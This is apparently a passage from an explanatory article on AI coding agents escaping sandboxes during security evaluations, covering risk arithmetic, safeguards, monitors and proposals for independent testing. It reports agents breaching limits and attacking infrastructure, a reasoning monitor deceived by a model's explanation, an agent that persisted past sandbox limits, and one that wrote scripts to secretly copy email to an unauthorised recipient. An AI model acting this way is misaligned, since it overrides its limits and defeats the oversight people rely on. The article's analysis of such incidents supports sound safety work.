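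The July attack is harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Under standard security advice, which OpenAI has since adopted, the package store shouldn't have had a general route to the internet and somebody should have been watching. But OpenAI and Anthropic both employ specialists in this kind of security, and Anthropic still didn't notice an open connection for months, so an ordinary company is unlikely to do better.

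The disagreement is partly about which factor in the risk will change fastest. Let *q* be the chance that a system has an open route, *f* the chance that an agent finds and uses it, and *d* the damage that follows. Then, roughly,

expected harm = *q* × *f* × *d*.

The expected harm from an agent getting past its limits is the product of how often it tries (*f*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*), and the damage each success does (*d*). Better engineering lowers *q*. A more capable agent may raise both *f* and *d*, because it searches more thoroughly for ways past the limits and can do more once it gets past them. If a new model doubles both, the company has to cut *q* to a quarter of its previous value to keep the expected harm the same. This calculation understates the engineering needed, because an agent that discovers unknown flaws also raises *q*.

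Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The July agents came nowhere near doing this. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that agents have already taken over a large part of a developer's own computing infrastructure.

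Developers have sometimes acted on this reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for general release, though it expected wider release of similar models to become appropriate as defences improved. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a similar delay by OpenAI in August. The company began releasing Astra in September but, according to a later Axios report, reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

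For most work, a company doesn't have to choose between the two positions, because it can reduce an agent's access as the model becomes more capable. Even a stronger model has little to exploit if the agent can reach only a test database and an approved package registry. Giving the same agent production credentials is much riskier, and a developer doesn't need to do that to fix a failing test. The company should refuse access outright where the task requires powerful permissions and a single mistake would be intolerable. The July attack is good evidence that some models already warrant such a refusal when their product safeguards are off.

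### How closely the tests resemble ordinary work

The security tests were more likely to lead to trouble than a developer's everyday work because the agents were told to attack something, often couldn't complete the task legitimately, and worked for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

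Anthropic's checks on past transcripts are further evidence for the product safeguards. The misuse classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents that the company first reported, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing real was at stake. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from Claude Code's reviewer.

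Agents have also behaved in worrying ways during ordinary work. Enterprise DNA reports that OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox limit, but a newer model built for long tasks kept trying. OpenAI paused internal use of the newer model and rebuilt the controls before restoring access. IT Brief New Zealand describes another internal case, in which a model tried to clear some stuck programs by ending every process it was allowed to end. The command timed out before it ran. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

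Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, agrees in an SC Media commentary that the July test was not typical of how companies use agents. But his team has presented seven cases of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. In each case, trusted software outside the sandbox acted on the output of a confined agent, much as the developer's editor might run a package that her agent had altered.

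A laptop also lacks some protections that a laboratory has. Nobody watches its network traffic overnight, and it may hold forgotten credentials like the token at PocketOS. The developer doesn't order her agent to attack anyone, but an attacker could plant an instruction to do so. The task may also be impossible within the agent's limits, for instance if only a change to production data would make the test pass. She should tell the agent to stop and report in such cases.

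### What would settle the question

There are still too few comparisons between models to show a trend. In a simulated version of the malicious-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. When Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Newer models may be less willing to cause harm even as they become more able to. But in the package simulation, the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could differ.

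These figures measure what models choose to do, but a company also needs to know what its controls would stop. Karliner recommends testing the whole system, including the model, tools, credentials, network and surrounding software. Testers could run several generations of models in identical copies of a company's system, with product safeguards on and then off. Some copies would follow the recommended configuration, while others would contain a deliberate mistake, such as an open connection or a credential with too many rights. In each test, they would record how often an agent crossed the boundary, how far it got, and whether anyone stopped it in time.

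The published rates would need the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that reveals little without knowing how many of those runs had a working internet connection. Even a perfect score has limits. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

3 / *n*.

A sandbox that goes a thousand test runs without a breach could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 breaches in 100,000 sessions. Runs are not independent if agents can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did, so testers also have to run many agents at once.

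The testers should not work for the company that sells the system. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but doubts that six people can audit such a company. Test results will also go out of date quickly, so each major model would need a new round of tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

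If correctly configured systems kept holding as models improved, the case for relying on known engineering would be strong. If they failed more often with each generation, companies would have good reason to withhold access from the strongest models. Sound configurations might also hold while the damage from a single mistake kept rising. Companies would then have to publish how often they make such mistakes, because how much access was safe to give would depend on that rate.
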